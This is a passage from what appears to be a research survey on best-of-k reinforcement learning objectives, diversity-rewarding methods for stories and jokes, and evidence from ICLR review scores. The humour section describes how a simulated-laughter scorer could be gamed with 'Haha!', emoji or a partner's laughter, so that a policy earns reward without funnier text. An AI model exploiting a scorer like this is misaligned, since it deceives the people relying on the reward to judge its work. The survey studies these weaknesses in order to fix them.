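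Max@k requires multiplying the ratios for all k outputs in a group. If eight outputs have each become 10% more likely, the group's factor is 1.1⁸, or 2.14. Calculating such products for every group takes too long when there are many groups. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product with 1 plus the sum of the changes, which here gives 1.8. This approximation is poor for changes that large but good for small ones. If each output became only 1% more likely, both methods would give about 1.08. The approximation also lets the algorithm keep using a formula based on sorted rewards.

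Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on about 2,500 programming problems, with eight outputs per problem. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. The table shows the average best reward from one output and from 128.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 / 128 outputs | LiveCodeBench, 1 / 128 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 / 0.710 | 0.266 / 0.598 |
| Ordinary GRPO, one pass through the data | 0.401 / 0.701 | 0.343 / 0.608 |
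| Ordinary GRPO, four passes | 0.404 / 0.703 | 0.347 / 0.627 |
| Pass@K Policy Optimization | 0.385 / 0.647 | 0.333 / 0.530 |
| Max@k objective with GRPO's baseline | 0.389 / 0.693 | 0.338 / 0.579 |
| Max@k with the off-policy correction | 0.370 / 0.718 | 0.338 / 0.616 |

The new method improved on the untrained model on every measure, but its advantage over ordinary training was small. On CodeContests, it scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary training with 128 outputs and 3.1 points lower with one. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training beat it on both measures, although that training took longer.

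It is surprising that Pass@K Policy Optimization did poorly, since it succeeded in Walder and Karkhanis's experiments. It may have done poorly because its credits are never negative. Zhang, Gao and colleagues consider this property an advantage for RSPO, since lowering an output's probability can make training unstable. But updates without negative credits may also cause the kind of entropy collapse that Jiang and colleagues saw. GRPO's baseline, which makes some credits negative, raised the result with 128 outputs on all five of Bagirov and colleagues' test sets. Pass@K Policy Optimization might also have done better with a larger sample, since the experiment used only eight outputs per problem.

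In the same paper, ordinary training cut the share of CodeContests problems solved in one attempt from 21% to 9% when a program earned a reward only for passing every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised the solve rate to 26%. A reward of 1 for a delighted reader and 0 for anyone else could be just as hard to learn from. The predicted probability of delight would be easier because it can give partial credit.

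### Drafts that respond to earlier drafts

Max@k training usually assumes that the policy writes its drafts independently. Poiani and colleagues show what is lost under this assumption, using a choice between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option gives a reward of 1 25% of the time and otherwise nothing. In a version with invented numbers, the safe option gives a reward of 0.5 90% of the time and otherwise nothing, and the policy has two attempts.

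If both attempts come from the same random mix of the two options, the expected best reward is at most about 0.53. Planning one safe attempt and one risky attempt raises it to 0.59. The best plan starts with the safe option and tries the risky one only if the safe one succeeded, which gives 0.61. Similarly, a writer who already has one decent draft can risk trying something strange, while a writer whose first draft failed may do better to make another safe attempt.

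Poiani and colleagues prove that the advantage of adapting can reach about 24% in some problems when there are many attempts. Besides its current situation, the policy needs to track only the best reward so far and the reward already collected in the current attempt. That result assumes a single known reward. With several readers, the policy would also need to track which of them already had a draft they liked.

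### Where the learning goes under a KL penalty

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) derives the policy that maximizes pass@k minus a KL penalty. "Sharpening" here means training that makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve but reduces the range of problems it can solve with many attempts.

Let p₀ be the reference model's success rate on a prompt and p* the best policy's. The two are related by

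log(p* / (1 − p*)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + k(1 − p*)^(k−1) / β.

With k = 1, training adds the same amount, 1/β, to the log odds of success on every prompt. With a larger k, the amount depends on how often the policy already succeeds. For β = 0.5, solving the equation gives these success rates.

| Reference model | Best policy, k = 1 | Best policy, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 34% |
| 50% | 88% | 61% |
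| 80% | 97% | 81% |

Training for four attempts helps more on the hard prompt and much less on the easier ones. A policy that succeeds 61% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four attempts, so moving further from the reference model isn't worth the penalty. This explains why pass@k training can solve more hard problems but reduce single-attempt accuracy. It can't help when the reference model never succeeds, because the best policy then never succeeds either.

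Because the only change is in how strongly each prompt affects training, a developer can reach the same optimum without comparing groups of outputs. Matrenok and colleagues first measure the reference model's success rate on each prompt, then use it to scale the rewards or the KL penalty. This approach, called KAPPO, can train with just one new output per prompt. They trained two models on mathematics problems and tested them on the 2026 AIME competition. Models trained for k above 1 usually gained less than ordinarily trained models when given one attempt, but did better than them when given many.

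On hard MATH problems, KAPPO performed about as well as Pass@K Policy Optimization while generating fewer outputs during training. The number of samples in that comparison was equal to k, which is the weakest setting for Pass@K Policy Optimization. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from focusing more on hard prompts.

### When image generators lose their advantage

Ordinary training can improve a typical output while making the best of many outputs worse. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, measure this by comparing the reward quantiles of an image generator before and after training. If ΔQ(u) is the change in the quantile at level u, averaged over prompts, the trained model's advantage with N images is

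∫ ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

A gain anywhere in the distribution counts equally with one image, but with 128 images nearly all the weight falls on the top few percent, so a small loss there can outweigh a large gain in the middle.

Wang and Ying generated 128 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their hardest test, GenEval2, uses prompts that describe several objects with particular properties, and a vision-language model checks whether the image contains them. The table gives average scores for the best of N images. FlowGRPO and GRPO-Guard are ordinary training methods, and Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO) is the paper's new method.

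| Model | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.180 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.219 | 0.414 | 0.541 | 0.647 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.240 | 0.428 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| QUPO | 0.229 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.700 |

FlowGRPO's lead over the untrained model disappeared between the best of four images and the best of eight, and GRPO-Guard's disappeared between the best of eight and the best of 16. Two other ordinary methods, compared with the same model under different sampling settings, lost their lead by 64 images. On the most complicated prompts, training barely changed the score for one image and lowered the score for the best of 128.

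QUPO maximizes a weighted sum of the best-of-k rewards for k from 1 up to a chosen limit, so training accounts for both single images and large batches. On GenEval2, it scored higher than the untrained model for every number of images tested. On another set of complex prompts, its lead shrank from 0.047 with one image to 0.002 with 128, so there it mainly prevented the loss seen with FlowGRPO. Results were similar on BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images.

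The result closest to artistic taste was more favorable to ordinary training. Wang and Ying trained models on PickScore, which predicts people's preferences between images, and tested them with HPSv2, another preference model. The trained models kept roughly the same advantage whether they generated one image or 128. For writing legible text in an image, the advantage shrank with more images but stayed positive.

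Ordinary training therefore doesn't necessarily damage the best outputs. It may do so mainly when success requires a rare combination, such as the right number of flamingos and rabbits. General visual appeal may be easier to improve across the whole range of outputs. But both preference models predict broad appeal, and no one asked people to choose from the 128 images, so the test can't show whether training removed images that a minority would have loved.

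### Which kind of variety survives

Walder and Karkhanis found that training with a larger k kept entropy higher, as did Zhang, Gao and colleagues. Without a penalty, a policy can still maximize max@k by always writing the same text. But the flattening that Nishimori and colleagues describe leaves little pressure to become that narrow, so a KL penalty or the end of training can stop the policy before it reaches that point.

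Matrenok and colleagues also derive the best penalized policy for rewards that aren't just right or wrong. Each text's probability is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp((k/β) ∫ F(r)^(k−1) dr), for r up to the text's own reward,

where F(r) is the share of the policy's outputs with a reward of r or less. Improving a draft counts for little in a range that one of the other k − 1 drafts would probably exceed anyway.

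Stories A, B and C, with mean ratings of 7.0, 6.5 and 3.7, show what this preserves. If they start out equally likely and β = 1, the best policies write them in these proportions.

| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, k = 1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| Best of 2 | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Best of 8 | 37% | 32% | 31% |

The best-of-eight policy is the most varied, but mostly because it still writes C, which most readers dislike, 31% of the time. Someone who sees eight drafts and picks the one with the highest mean rating will almost always get A, but someone who sees only one draft will get C almost a third of the time.

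Higher entropy can therefore mean that a policy has kept more of its bad outputs. A larger k doesn't make the good outputs more varied, because the pass@k optimum keeps them in the same relative proportions as in the reference model at every k.

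## Experiments on stories, jokes and other creative tasks

If training keeps good stories in their original proportions, unusual ones stay rare. Giving unusual good stories extra weight can make them more common, and researchers have tried this on stories, jokes and short creative exercises. None of the experiments below uses an upper quantile of human ratings, a variance bonus or the share of human readers who are delighted in its reward. The closest one rewards predicted laughter, but the prediction comes from a language model, with no human readers involved.

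### Extra weight for unusual winners

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. If readers preferred text w to text l, the loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))]).

Training lowers this loss by raising the winner's probability more than the loser's, both relative to the reference model. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) multiply the loss by a weight δ that is larger when the winner is unlike the other stories for the same prompt. They call this diversified DPO (DDPO).

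To find the weights, the researchers measure each story's average embedding distance from the other stories for its prompt, then rescale these distances so that the smallest becomes 0 and the average becomes 1. For example, four stories with average distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 get weights of 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. Each pair takes the weight of its winning story, so a pair won by the most typical story has no effect on training, while one won by the most unusual story counts more than twice as much as one won by a story of average distance.

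A short calculation shows how strong this preference for unusual stories could become. Suppose readers compare stories a and b many times and choose a with probability p. The weighted loss is lowest when the fitted reward of a exceeds that of b by

log(p / (1 − p)) + log(δₐ / δ_b).

The weight therefore has the same effect as adding log δ to each story's score. If story a has a weight of 2.29 and story b has 0.57, the two tie even when a wins only 20% of their comparisons. The effect in the experiment was probably much milder, because training used each story about once and would have stopped well short of this optimum.

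Chung and colleagues apply the same weight to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which needs no reference model. Its loss is

−log π(w|x) − λ · log σ(log odds(w) − log odds(l)), where odds(y) = π(y|x) / (1 − π(y|x)).

The diversified version, DORPO, multiplies both terms by δ.

The training data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write stories for them. It included about 421,000 stories for 96,000 prompts. Each story had a score based on readers' votes, and the median score was 2 and the highest 23,079. Indifferent readers needn't vote, so a Reddit score is in one way closer to a count of enthusiasts than to a mean rating, but it also depends on how many people saw the story. Pairing the stories then reduced these scores to a winner and a loser in each pair.

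At least half of the prompts had only two stories. When there are two, each is as far from the other as the other is from it, so both get a weight of 1 and the pair has the same effect as in ordinary DPO. The method can favor unusual stories only when a prompt has three or more.

The researchers measured quality with a model that predicts Reddit votes, whose predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the real scores. They measured diversity by the average distance between four stories for the same prompt, using one embedding for meaning and another for style. The best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was trained with weights that combined both kinds of distance. Its stories were nearly as diverse as the human ones. Its predicted votes were only slightly below those of GPT-4o, a much larger 2024 model, when told to avoid repeating its earlier stories. Some versions that used only one kind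 of distance had lower predicted votes than ordinary DPO.

Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. Three of them judged each comparison, and the majority decided. The table shows how often they chose each side, excluding undecided cases.

| Question | DDPO against GPT-4o | DDPO against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set has the highest-quality story? | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |
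| Which set is more diverse? | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |

The first question is about the best story in each set, so it is a human version of the best-of-four test. The result against GPT-4o is encouraging, but the difference from ordinary DPO wasn't statistically significant. Each comparison covered only 50 prompts, and the judges read 100-word summaries, which may have hidden weak prose. The majority vote also doesn't show whether the judges who disagreed had different favorites.

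Chung and colleagues compared DDPO with DivPO, an earlier method that is closer to training on a top fraction. Their version of DivPO takes winners from the top quarter of stories by votes, favoring the most unusual, and uses the least unusual stories from the bottom quarter as losers. Its stories often had slightly higher predicted votes than DDPO's but were less varied.

DDPO's quality fell when each prompt had at most four stories, perhaps because more of the winning stories then had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but removed some of the added diversity.

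### Adding novelty and surprise

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend this approach with a method called CrPO. They multiply the DPO loss by

λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality,

where each score describes the winning text and lies between 0 and 1. If a text scores 0.3 for diversity, 0.5 for novelty and 0.8 for surprise, and these three terms have λ = 1, its pair gets a weight of 1.6. A more conventional winner with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 gets 0.4, so it has a quarter of the influence.

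Diversity is again the average distance from other preferred responses to the prompt. To measure novelty, the researchers calculate the average distance in meaning between the words in a text and compare it with the figure for the other preferred responses. A difference in either direction counts, so a text whose words are unusually closely related can also be novel. Surprise is high when a separate language model assigns the text a low probability, and quality is the score from a general reward model for chatbots.

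Training used about 42,000 preference samples from psychological tests of creativity. Only 1,498 were stories. In the largest group, with 10,865 samples, people had to imagine the consequences of an unusual situation, such as a society without money.

Ismayilzada and colleagues collected individual raters' scores but removed most of the disagreement before training. They first used an algorithm to drop raters whose scores seemed uninformative, then kept only responses on which all the remaining raters fully agreed. This rule excludes stories B and C but could keep story A, with its ten 7s. The researchers acknowledge that the filtering may hide genuine disagreement. The unfiltered ratings could be a good place to study it.

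In automatic tests, adding a term usually improved the trait it measured. For example, the model trained for surprise scored highest on surprise, without a large loss of general quality. A weight of 0.5 worked best for most terms, and higher weights helped little more.

In the human test, 15 people recruited online made 320 comparisons of sentence endings for four prompts. The model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines on creativity, including GPT-4o and ordinary DPO. The model also trained with the quality term did slightly worse, possibly because a general chatbot reward favors more conventional answers.

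These comparisons used the best four of each model's 16 responses, ranked by an automatic score that added up novelty, diversity, surprise and quality. That is a reasonable test for someone who will choose among many drafts, but a weaker measure of a typical response. The researchers also noticed that CrPO models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The training data included a few ideas for revenge and sabotage, which may have contributed.

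*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) tested CrPO on longer stories, which were demanding because CrPO had learned mostly from short answers. Its stories were more varied by most measures than those of the standard instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, but a language model rated them lower for relevance to the prompt (3.09 against 3.99 on a five-point scale) and coherence (3.45 against 3.69). A reward model trained on human preferences about writing rated CrPO's stories slightly higher than the standard model's, at 6.09 against 5.93 out of 10.

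Sahu and colleagues' own method restores some of the variety that stories lose in earlier training. It uses no reward, so it doesn't require deciding which readers to please. A base model, which has had no instruction tuning, writes the words where the choice is most uncertain, and an instruction-tuned model writes the rest. The researchers mark the base model's passages with special symbols and train the tuned model to imitate 12,000 of these mixed texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model's outputs were more varied than CrPO's by most measures and scored 3.39 for relevance. Across the study, people found the new method's outputs more creative than those of the instruction-tuned models in 70.3% of comparisons.

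### Predicted laughter as a reward

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to be funny in conversations about everyday office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet. A partner model sometimes teased it, complained or joked. After each reply, a third model, GLM-4.5-Air, played a participant in the conversation, and the reward depended on how likely its next response was to begin with laughter. If L is the natural logarithm of that probability, the humor score for a reply is

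max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4.

A reply scored 1 if laughter was certain and 0 if the chance of laughter was about one in 100 million or less. Other parts of the reward encouraged the model to stay on topic and avoid repeating itself.

This reward resembles a delight probability, but its probability of laughter comes from a single simulated listener, so it doesn't estimate how many people would laugh. The reward also uses the logarithm of that probability, so every doubling of the chance of laughter adds the same 0.038 to the score, even a rise from one in a million to two in a million. Compared with a delight probability, it therefore puts more weight on the dullest replies and less on the best ones.

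The audience model was also easy to fool. Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised L by an average of 6.36, which multiplies the predicted chance of laughter by almost 580. A laughing emoji raised L by 5.75. Larson added these cues deliberately to look for weaknesses, and the trained policy did not learn to add them by itself.

Removing laughter from the policy's replies before scoring them wasn't enough, because the partner's laughter also raised the audience model's scores. After the partner had laughed, the policy's next reply scored about 0.10 higher than it did when Larson removed that laughter from the transcript. A policy could therefore score higher even if its own reply wasn't funny.

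Larson then removed laughter from both speakers' messages in the copy that the audience model read. This reduced the effect of "Haha!", "lol" and six similar cues on L almost to zero. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still raised L by 4.4 to 5.6, because the filter didn't recognize them. The policy rarely used them, so they can't explain the training results, but it might have learned to use them in a longer or more aggressive run.

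Larson trained the model in three successive runs, and only the last used the corrected scorer. Before that run, Larson set a target of raising the humor score by 0.015 over the original model. The gain was 0.0092, and two repeated evaluations with new conversations gave 0.0148 and 0.0086, all below the target. On the logarithmic scale, a gain of 0.0092 means the predicted chance of laughter rose by about 18%, while the target required about 32%. Before the correction, a single "Haha!" would have been worth about 0.35.

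A combined score for humor, relevance, repetition and formatting improved more clearly, from 0.652 to 0.742. The number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000, so most of the improvement seems to come from avoiding bad conversations rather than making good ones funnier. The variety of three-word sequences hardly changed.

No one rated the trained model's jokes, so we don't know whether people would find them funnier. The scorer was also noisy, so the small gain doesn't rule out a reward for delight. When Larson sent the scorer 200 requests at once, repeated scores for the same conversation typically differed by 1.4 to 1.7 log units, several times the 0.28 units needed to reach the target. Training sent only 24 requests at once and averaged over many replies, so noise may have been less of a problem there.

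Larson also tested a reward based on surprise. It required a reply to be far from the ordinary continuation of a conversation but close to one that a model wrote when expecting a twist. It passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words in random order. A fluency check caught the scrambled replies, but a later version that combined the surprise and fluency tests also rejected some witty ones.

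CrPO's surprise term has a similar weakness in principle, since scrambled text is highly improbable. But CrPO uses surprise only to weight responses that people wrote and other people liked, and the policy can't change those responses to earn a higher weight. In Larson's approach, the scorer judges text that the policy writes, so the policy could learn to raise its score without writing better text.

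Human ratings don't automatically solve the problem. Larson trained another scorer on people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions, and it learned to rank new captions. But when it scored conversational replies, its rankings were negatively correlated with the audience model's predictions of laughter. In an informal review, an author favored the audience model, but the disagreement shows that a sense of humor is hard to transfer from one setting to another.

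### Picking one joke out of fifty

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used a model of audience preferences to choose jokes, without training the policy. They entered a competition in which models wrote jokes that had to include certain words or respond to a headline. For each task, several language models produced 50 candidates, and the preference model picked the one people seemed most likely to prefer.

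The preference model compares two jokes on 17 features, including wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. A language model judges which joke has more of each feature, and a simple regression estimates how much each difference matters to people. The researchers fitted the model separately to three datasets. The table shows how often each version predicted which joke people chose, where guessing would score 50%.

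| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on hired raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Hired raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Humor Arena is a website where visitors compare jokes. The version trained on Reddit votes predicted Reddit votes very well but did no better than chance elsewhere. This may be because audiences have different tastes, though votes also depend on when people saw a joke and how many others saw it. The version trained on hired raters predicted Reddit votes better than it predicted new choices from its own dataset, so differences in taste can't be the whole explanation.

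In the competition, people compared jokes from different systems. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. This shows that generating many jokes and selecting one can work well, but we can't tell from the ranking how much the audience model helped and how much was due to the strong language models that wrote the candidates.

The same data might help train a reward for delight. Visitors to Humor Arena could choose one joke, say that both were good or say that both were bad. Tikhonov and Ivanov discarded the "both good" and "both bad" answers because they don't identify a winner. But those answers are evidence of absolute quality, which a choice between two jokes can't provide. The dataset has only 2,543 comparisons in total, though.

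### Shared standards for good writing

Two newer methods improve writing by rewarding shared standards more accurately. *Rewarding Creativity* uses a reward model that explains its choices, and this model agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs of stories. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size agreed on 54.1%, barely better than guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2025, agreed on 60.0%. Two screenwriters wouldn't always agree with each other, so the best possible score may be well below 100%.

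To use this model in training, the researchers sample several stories for a prompt and pick one at random as the reference. Every other story earns +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. If the comparisons are accurate, a story better than a share u of the policy's outputs earns 2u − 1 on average. A story at the 90th percentile earns 0.80, and one at the 99th earns 0.98. The reward rises linearly with rank, so the very best stories get no extra weight, however much better they are.

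Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons, preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, and rated the rest as ties. Against a model trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, the figures were 66.8% and 20.9%. Predicting shared judgments better can therefore produce stories that people like more. The evaluation measured preference, coherence, creativity and engagement, but not how much the stories for one prompt differed from one another.

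*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each response against a rubric, a list of weighted requirements for the prompt. A language model checks which requirements the response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. If three requirements have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a story that fails only the last earns 0.8. A story that meets all three earns 1, whether readers find it competent or thrilling.

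Rubric training can get stuck if the policy never meets an important requirement. Hou and colleagues add the requirements that the policy misses most to some prompts, keep the resulting responses that score above the ordinary average, and train the policy to produce them without the extra instructions. They stop adding requirements to prompts once this no longer helps much.

On a creative-writing benchmark, the method raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 64.9 to 71.0. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised a diversity score for sets of six responses by 5.8% relative to the untrained model. The method's temporary help seems to widen the search for good responses, but its reward has no term for diversity or for disagreement between readers.

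### What each study rewarded and changed

| Study | What training or selection favored | Whose judgments | Measure of diversity | Effect on quality | Effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Preferred stories, with more weight for unusual ones | Reddit voters | Embedding distance in meaning and style; choices by five authors | Best model close to GPT-4o on predicted votes; no significant difference from DPO in the human test | Close to human stories; judges preferred it to DPO, 62% to 26% |
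| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Preferred responses, weighted by diversity, novelty, surprise and sometimes quality | Raters in creativity tests who fully agreed | Embedding distance; number of distinct responses | People found the best version more creative than four baselines | Higher than the baselines |
| Sahu and colleagues | Imitation of texts partly written by a base model | None in training | Several measures of meaning and story structure | More creative in 70.3% of human comparisons; less relevant on Llama | Higher by most measures |
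| Larson | Predicted laughter, relevance and little repetition | A language model | Variety of three-word sequences | Humor score up 0.0092, below the target of 0.015 | Almost no change |
| Tikhonov and Ivanov | The joke an audience model ranks first out of 50 | Visitors to a joke-comparison site | None for the final jokes | First place in two languages and second in one | Not applicable, since the policy wasn't trained |
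| *Rewarding Creativity* | Stories preferred to a random alternative | Screenwriters and language models | None among its metrics | Preferred to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.1% to 25.4% | Unknown |
| Hou and colleagues | Weighted share of requirements met | A language model | Score for sets of six responses | Writing benchmark up 6.0 points | Up 5.8% |

The first two methods come closest to protecting unusual work, but a text can be unusual without dividing its readers. A story about a bear prince may differ from every other response to a prompt and still get a 7 from everyone, while a familiar love story may get both 10s and 1s. Weighting stories by their distance from other stories favors the bear prince story, even though only the love story has a minority of readers who love it, which is what an upper-quantile objective would reward.

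### Why measures of diversity disagree

Word-based measures are based on counts of repeated phrases or on how far a program can compress a set of texts. They take little computation, but formatting can distort them. Chung and colleagues found that stories from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored as very diverse on these measures but varied less in meaning than the DPO models' stories. DeepSeek-R1 often used headings, bullet points and other formatting symbols, which made the text more varied without adding new ideas. In the same tests, word-based measures roughly followed diversity of meaning but had no clear relationship with diversity of style.

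Measures of diversity in meaning can also conflict. The table shows some of Sahu and colleagues' results for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Higher numbers mean more diversity.

| Measure | Standard model | CrPO | CreativeInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.309 | 0.350 | 0.458 |
| Effective number of distinct stories | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.04 |
| Difference in story structure | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

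CreativeInstruct is the most diverse by three measures and the least diverse by semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups texts with the same meaning and is highest when every text is in its own group. The measure may suit short answers better than stories, because two stories with the same plot can differ in enough details to end up in separate groups.

To compare story structure, a language model represents each story as a network of characters, places and events. It replaces names with general labels, then estimates how many changes would turn one network into the other, relative to the size of the larger one. Renaming a wizard therefore doesn't affect the score, though changing what the wizard does can affect it a lot. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a model trained on the mixed texts without the special symbols had a higher embedding distance than CreativeInstruct (0.391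 against 0.301) but a lower structural difference (0.376 against 0.478). Its stories may have varied more in subject or wording than in plot.

A set of stories can also look diverse because some ignore the prompt. One prompt in Chung and colleagues' data was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote four stories about people who doubt themselves after gaining power. The model trained with DDPO wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets sea spirits while diving, and a young bear prince. The second set is more interesting, but the connection between the diving child and the prompt isn't obvious. Embedding distance doesn't distinguish a fresh interpretation from an irrelevant story, so a separate relevance check is useful.

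People judge diversity more reliably when the difference is large. Chung and colleagues' judges almost always agreed that DDPO's stories were more diverse than GPT-4o's, with an agreement score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement fell to 0.12 when they compared DDPO with ordinary DPO. The judges read only summaries, so they could assess plots but not voice or style.

NoveltyBench, which Ismayilzada and colleagues used, comes closer to measuring what a reader wants from several drafts. It counts two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Human annotators judged about a thousand pairs this way, and a classifier was trained on their judgments. In the benchmark's quality score, a repeated response earns nothing. Later responses also count for less, on the assumption that a reader has an 80% chance of continuing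 to the next one. A set of three different stories, each worth 6, scores 6, but it scores about 4.0 if the second story repeats the first. CrPO models had the highest novelty on this benchmark, but a model trained simply to imitate highly rated human responses had higher quality.

This still assumes that everyone benefits from the same differences. A more direct test would be to have many readers rate every story in a set. If they all have the same favorite, the other stories add nothing for a reader who keeps only one. If readers' ratings of their own favorites average well above the ratings of any single story, the variety serves different tastes.

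## Observational evidence on whether disagreement is worth rewarding

A few very high ratings might mean that a work suits a lasting taste or has a strength most raters missed, or they might be luck. Research funders face the same problem, because a panel's average score can lead them to reject a proposal that one reviewer loves.

### A second chance for rejected papers

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The idea assumes that a lone supporter knows something that is not reflected in the average score. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested this assumption on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference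 that publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers.

Wang studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used only four possible scores. Three to five people reviewed each paper, so the spread in scores is across reviewers. To simulate accepting 10% more papers each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers by several rules and took the top of each ranking. Wang then checked how often other researchers cited those papers over the next two years, measured as a percentile among submissions from the same year.

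Three invented papers show how the rules differ.

| Paper | Scores | Mean | Highest score | Gap between top two | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 5, 5 | 5.3 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Y | 8, 3, 3 | 4.7 | 8 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Z | 6, 6, 1 | 4.3 | 6 | 0 | 5.6 |

Paper X ranks first by panel mean, and paper Y ranks first by highest score. Ranking by variance can't separate Y, which has one admirer, from Z, which has one detractor. Wang's measure of minority support is meant to pick out papers like Y. It is the gap between a paper's two highest scores, minus the gap predicted from the panel mean and the number of reviewers.

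The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over a lottery among the rejected papers.

| Rule | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Score variance | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Minority support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Selecting papers by variance or minority support did not clearly beat the lottery. Ranking by variance did 4.72 points worse than ranking by the panel mean, with an interval from 1.18 to 7.59. The best way for the conference to accept a few more good papers would have been to lower its cutoff slightly.

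Variance beat minority support by 3.0 points, which is odd if lone supporters are the valuable part of disagreement. One possible reason is that Wang removed the effect of the panel mean from minority support but not from variance.

The case against variance isn't completely settled. Variance clearly beat the lottery by 3.6 points when Wang counted citations over three years, and by 3.8 when Wang left out the 2024 papers. Wang treats these results as exploratory because they come from several overlapping comparisons. Earlier studies also disagree. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that ICLR papers with less consistent reviews had more citations, even among rejected papers. Barnett and colleagues (2018) found no such link among 227 funded grant applications, but their data left out rejected ones, where lone supporters are probably most common.

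People may also use disagreement better than a formula does. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied ARPA-E, a US energy research agency where program directors choose the projects. The directors tended to fund proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. A director can read the reviews and find out why the reviewers disagreed. A reviewer with a real golden ticket might likewise know something that a score doesn't record, so Wang's test of scores can't settle whether golden tickets work.

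### What the result means for a tail reward

With so few reviewers, the 90% quantile of a paper's scores is its highest score, so the highest-score rule is an upper-quantile rule. It did almost as well as the mean, but it seems to have worked mainly because papers with a high top score also tend to have a high mean. The mean and the number of reviewers together explain about 60% of the variation in the highest score. When Wang ranked papers by the unexplained part, the gain over a lottery disappeared (−1.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 1.2).

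A matched comparison gave a similar result. Wang paired papers from the same year with the same mean score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had any score high enough for acceptance. Across the 698 pairs with citation data, the papers with such a score did only 0.17 points better on citations, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8.

These results don't directly test a variance bonus. Wang ranked papers by variance alone, whereas a bonus adds some of the spread to the mean. With a small bonus, the mean would still mostly determine the ranking, so it should do less harm than ranking by variance alone. But the matched comparison gives little reason to expect a bonus to help, and a large one could do harm. With the mean plus one standard deviation, Z scores 6.7 and X scores 5.8, so Z moves ahead of X because one reviewer hated it. This is in addition to the problem that a score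 with a variance bonus can fall when a rating improves.

However, comparing average percentiles can hide a rule's success at finding outstanding papers. Suppose one rule picks ten papers that all end up at the 60th percentile, and another picks nine at the 50th and one at the 99th. The first rule has the higher average, 60 to 54.9, even though only the second found an outstanding paper. Golden tickets are meant to find such papers, and Wang acknowledges that "a null on the mean is not a null on the tail." Wang also could not verify a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers, and some of those may have been papers that a lone supporter was right to back.

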